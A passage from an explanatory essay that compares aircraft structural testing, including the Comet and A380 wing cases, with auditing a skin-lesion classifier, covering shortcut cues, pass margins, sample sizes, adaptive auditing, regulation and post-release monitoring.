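There were other causes too. Kobayashi and Terada add that de Havilland tested only part of a fuselage, fixed to a rigid wall, which reduced the strain on it. In his lecture *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, Withey (2019) points to a manufacturing defect at the bolt hole where the Elba aircraft's crack began. He calculated from the growth of cracks in other Comets that this aircraft should have lasted 1,272 flights, and it lasted 1,290. Some of that agreement must be luck, because in his formula cracks grow with the fifth power of the stress, so a stress 10% higher would shorten the life by 38%. Withey also reports that the official inquiry said only that the overpressure test "probably" made cracks less damaging, which seems the right degree of confidence.

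In 1956, British regulators began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already undergone strength tests. Manufacturers now normally test one airframe to ultimate load and another for fatigue.

Auditing a classifier can't strengthen it the way testing strengthened the Comet's cabin, because processing photographs doesn't change its weights. The same mistake is still possible if the developer tunes the model to the audit and then reports the result, or if clinics receive something other than what the auditor tested. For example, if the released program compresses photographs more heavily to save time, the auditor should test it with that compression.

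### How far the comparison holds

For a single loading condition, engineers can express severity as one number, so a wing that holds 150% of limit load in a given manoeuvre will also hold 120%. There is no such number for scale bars in images. The six that Winkler and colleagues tested had very different effects, and nobody could have ranked them beforehand.

Passing a harder-looking test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass easier ones. Suppose that a ruler raises a classifier's score by 0.3 and surgical ink lowers it by 0.3 (invented figures). The two errors cancel in a photograph with both, but a photograph with only a ruler scores 0.3 too high. An auditor who tested only the most cluttered photographs, those with both, would miss this error and approve the model.

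The other difference is that engineers have good theories of what happens between the cases they test. Statistically, one successful test of one wing is very weak evidence, because even if 95% of such wings would break, there would be a 5% chance of picking one that holds. One wing is enough because engineers know how stress spreads through a structure and how much the alloy varies from piece to piece. Copies of a classifier have identical weights, so they are more alike than any two wings, but the photographs vary, and no equation predicts how the model will respond to an untested kind of photograph. Under the standard in section 25.307, analysis could not replace testing for a classifier, because experience has not shown such analysis to be reliable.

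On the other hand, aircraft are more complicated than the usual objection to the comparison implies, because they too can pass a harder test and fail an easier one. The Comet's cabin survived twice its working pressure, then failed under ordinary pressure after enough repetitions. Engineers responded by adding a different kind of test. Their list of loading conditions is now long partly because accidents revealed conditions that earlier lists had left out, and the list of audits for a classifier could grow in the same way.

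Some features of a photograph, such as blur, also have a natural scale. A developer can measure how blurred the worst usable pictures from a clinic are, blur the test pictures somewhat more than that, and see how quickly accuracy drops. The developer still has to test several levels of blur, because accuracy may not drop smoothly.

The comparison works best for a change in how often the cue appears. Let w be the share of cancers that a clinic photographs with a ruler. The repaired classifier finds 85% of cancers with a ruler and 80% of those without, so the share it finds overall is

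w × 85% + (1 − w) × 80%.

The result lies between 80% and 85% for any value of w. Requiring every group to meet the pass mark therefore plays the same role for measuring habits as ultimate load does for a wing, because a model that meets the mark in the extreme cases also meets it for every mixture of them. This guarantee again assumes that accuracy within each group is the same at every clinic, and it doesn't cover a new camera or any other change that the groups don't describe.

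Developers can borrow mostly the practices of aircraft testing, not the physics. Engineers set the loads before they see the results, test beyond normal use, and leave a margin. This margin is different from a confidence limit, which allows for chance differences between samples of patients but not for a clinic whose patients or equipment differ from those in the test. A developer who needs the model to find 75% of cancers in use should therefore require more than 75% in the test. Decades of service support the factor of 1.5 used for aircraft, but lesion classifiers have no comparable record, so any margin for them is partly a guess.

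Aircraft also have operating limits, such as a maximum speed, and an instrument shows the pilot whether the aircraft is within them. "Use only with tested cameras" is a similar limit, but it will work only if the software checks the camera type and rejects photographs from untested cameras. A warning in the manual is much weaker, because a nurse may not know which type of camera the clinic bought.

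### Applying the pass marks

The repaired classifier found 80% of cancers without a ruler (128 of 160) but narrowly missed the required lower limit of 75%. The textbook approximation puts that limit at

0.80 − 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 160) = 73.8%.

More exact methods gave about 73%, so the classifier fails either way.

The classifier's lower limit is about 97% of the 75% pass mark, and the A380's wing broke at about 97% of ultimate load. The developer might therefore ask for the same treatment as Airbus, but the two shortfalls have different causes. The wing broke below its target, and Airbus had a calculation to guide the reinforcement. The classifier's best estimate is above its target, but it fails because 160 cancers are too few to exclude a rate below 75%. Calculation can't supply the missing evidence, so the developer would need more photographs, which cost much less than an airframe.

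If the classifier kept finding 80%, the textbook formula says that it would need

n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246 cancers

to bring the lower limit up to 75%, while the more exact methods require about 300. Neither is a good number to plan for. Even if the true rate is 80%, about half of all samples will come out lower, so a test of that size would fail about half the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the developer needs about 760 cancers. Only 8% of the photographs in the invented data show a cancer without a ruler, so 760 of them means collecting about 9,500 photographs.

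A classifier that really found 85% of these cancers would need only about 180 of them to have the same chance of passing. Improving the model may therefore take less work than proving a small margin.

The ruler requirement is easier to settle. The measured effect equals the limit of 2 percentage points, which is a weak pass under the current specification. If the true effect is 1 point, and the ruler and the neutral object lead to different verdicts on 3% of photographs, about 1,150 edited photographs would typically bring the upper confidence limit down to 2 points. Photographs of benign lesions are plentiful, and a program can do the editing.

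A test that produces no failures is easy to overrate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the classifier finds all of 60 cancers photographed with a new camera, it could still be missing up to 5% of such cancers. Reducing that limit to 1% would require 300 cancers without a miss. The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the model will meet.

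Given these results, the developer should not release the classifier for clinical decisions. The developer could instead run it at several clinics without showing clinicians its predictions. This would collect the missing cancer cases without exposing patients to the classifier's errors, if patients receive their usual care and enough of them have biopsies to establish the diagnosis.

### Audits that choose their next case

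All these calculations assume that the developer fixes the sample in advance. But many auditors, especially when each case takes an expert's time, try a few cases, look for more like the ones that failed, and stop when they are satisfied. Ordinary significance tests are invalid for such an audit, for the same reason that the developer can't keep adding photographs until the classifier passes.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat the audit as a series of bets. The hypothesis under test is that the model reaches a target score q in every subgroup above a certain size. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets that the true rate in a chosen subgroup is lower, say q − δ. After each case, the auditor's money is multiplied by

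p(Y; q − δ) / p(Y; q),

the probability of the outcome Y under the auditor's guess divided by its probability at the target.

With a target of 75% and a guess of 60%, each missed cancer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and each cancer found multiplies it by 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. If the model finds exactly 75% of cancers, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If it finds more, the auditor can expect to lose. So if the model meets the target, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%, whichever cases the auditor picks and whenever the betting stops. An auditor who reaches 20 can reject the model at the usual 5% level. The first version of the invented classifier found only 60% of cancers without a ruler, and an auditor making this bet would typically have reached 20 after about 55 such cancers.

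Approving a model is harder. Zhou and colleagues add a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing subgroup within a budget of m cases. They prove that no valid method can usefully reject this hypothesis before the budget runs out, because the next case could always reveal a weakness. Passing means that this particular auditor did not find a failing subgroup within the budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that it also shows the model to be sound in general only if the auditor would eventually find any failing subgroup, and only as the budget becomes very large.

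Their simulations show how much this condition matters. Audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed a simulated question-answering system that had planted weaknesses, while an auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases to reject it. An audit can therefore sometimes reach a conclusion after 20 cases, as the paper claims, but an auditor searching for an unknown shortcut should not expect this.

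The researchers also audited a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor learnt to concentrate on the weak categories without being told what the categories were. All the experiments looked for subgroups that made up at least 5% of cases. Photographs of cancers without a ruler would be a large enough subgroup, but a shortcut that affects 1% of photographs, like the surgeons' ink in the invented data, might be too rare.

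Valid statistics also can't correct an error in the audit's own software. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own audits of two language models on five safety benchmarks and found that implementation details not visible in the reported numbers could produce the conclusions. None of the results met their six conditions for confirmatory evidence. The case study is small, but it is a good reason to keep the audit's code, settings and edited photographs with the release decision, so that someone else can repeat the audit.

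### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started to adapt aviation practice to machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper, the agency asks applicants to define the operating conditions, show that the data cover them, keep the test data independent of the training data and provide evidence that the model works on new cases. The first two requests closely resemble stating an aircraft's loads before testing it. In November 2025, the agency proposed more detailed specifications for consultation.

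In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups of patients and plan how to monitor the device in use. Under its final guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can describe planned changes, such as retraining, in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, those changes do not need a new application. This approach suits the invented classifier because every retrained copy needs its own audit.

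The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health or safety. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

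None of these documents contains a number comparable to the factor of 1.5. They use the terms "sufficiently representative" and "appropriate", so the developer has to choose the pass marks and defend them. That is reasonable while models and uses differ so much, but a developer can choose easy pass marks. A reviewer therefore has to examine the specification as closely as the results.

### After release

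Aircraft testing continues after certification. Airbus found cracks in the A380's front wing spar during its full-scale fatigue test. In May 2012, years after the aircraft had entered service, EASA issued the first version of an order for inspections and repairs (EASA's *Wings* is a later revision). The test revealed the problem in time for airlines to check their own aircraft for it.

A classifier's inputs are the easiest thing to watch. A program can record the camera type and the share of photographs with a ruler each day, without waiting for a diagnosis. If a clinic starts photographing every lesion with a ruler, that share jumps to 100%, and the developer can check the results before many patients are affected. This works only for attributes that someone has chosen to record.

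Errors are harder to track because many lesions classified as benign are never biopsied. A clinic's records will therefore contain most false alarms but few missed cancers, which will make the classifier look safer than it is. If the developer retrains the model on those records, some missed cancers will be labeled benign in the training data.

The remedy is to re-examine a random sample of the patients given benign verdicts. At the clinic without rulers, the repaired classifier would miss 40 cancers among 790 benign verdicts, or about 5%. If it slipped back to finding only 60% of cancers, that share would be nearly 10%. Re-examining about 180 of these patients, chosen at random, would give the clinic an 80% chance of noticing the difference, if the re-examination is accurate. The clinic should decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the classifier.

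A clinic that has stopped using a classifier should not restart merely because the developer has changed everything that looked suspicious. After the Comet crash near Elba, de Havilland's modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested", but they did not address fatigue of the cabin. The investigators learned more by making another Comet fail in the same way. The equivalent test for a classifier is to find the edit to an input that turns a correct verdict into the error the clinic reported, then check that the repaired version no longer responds to that edit.
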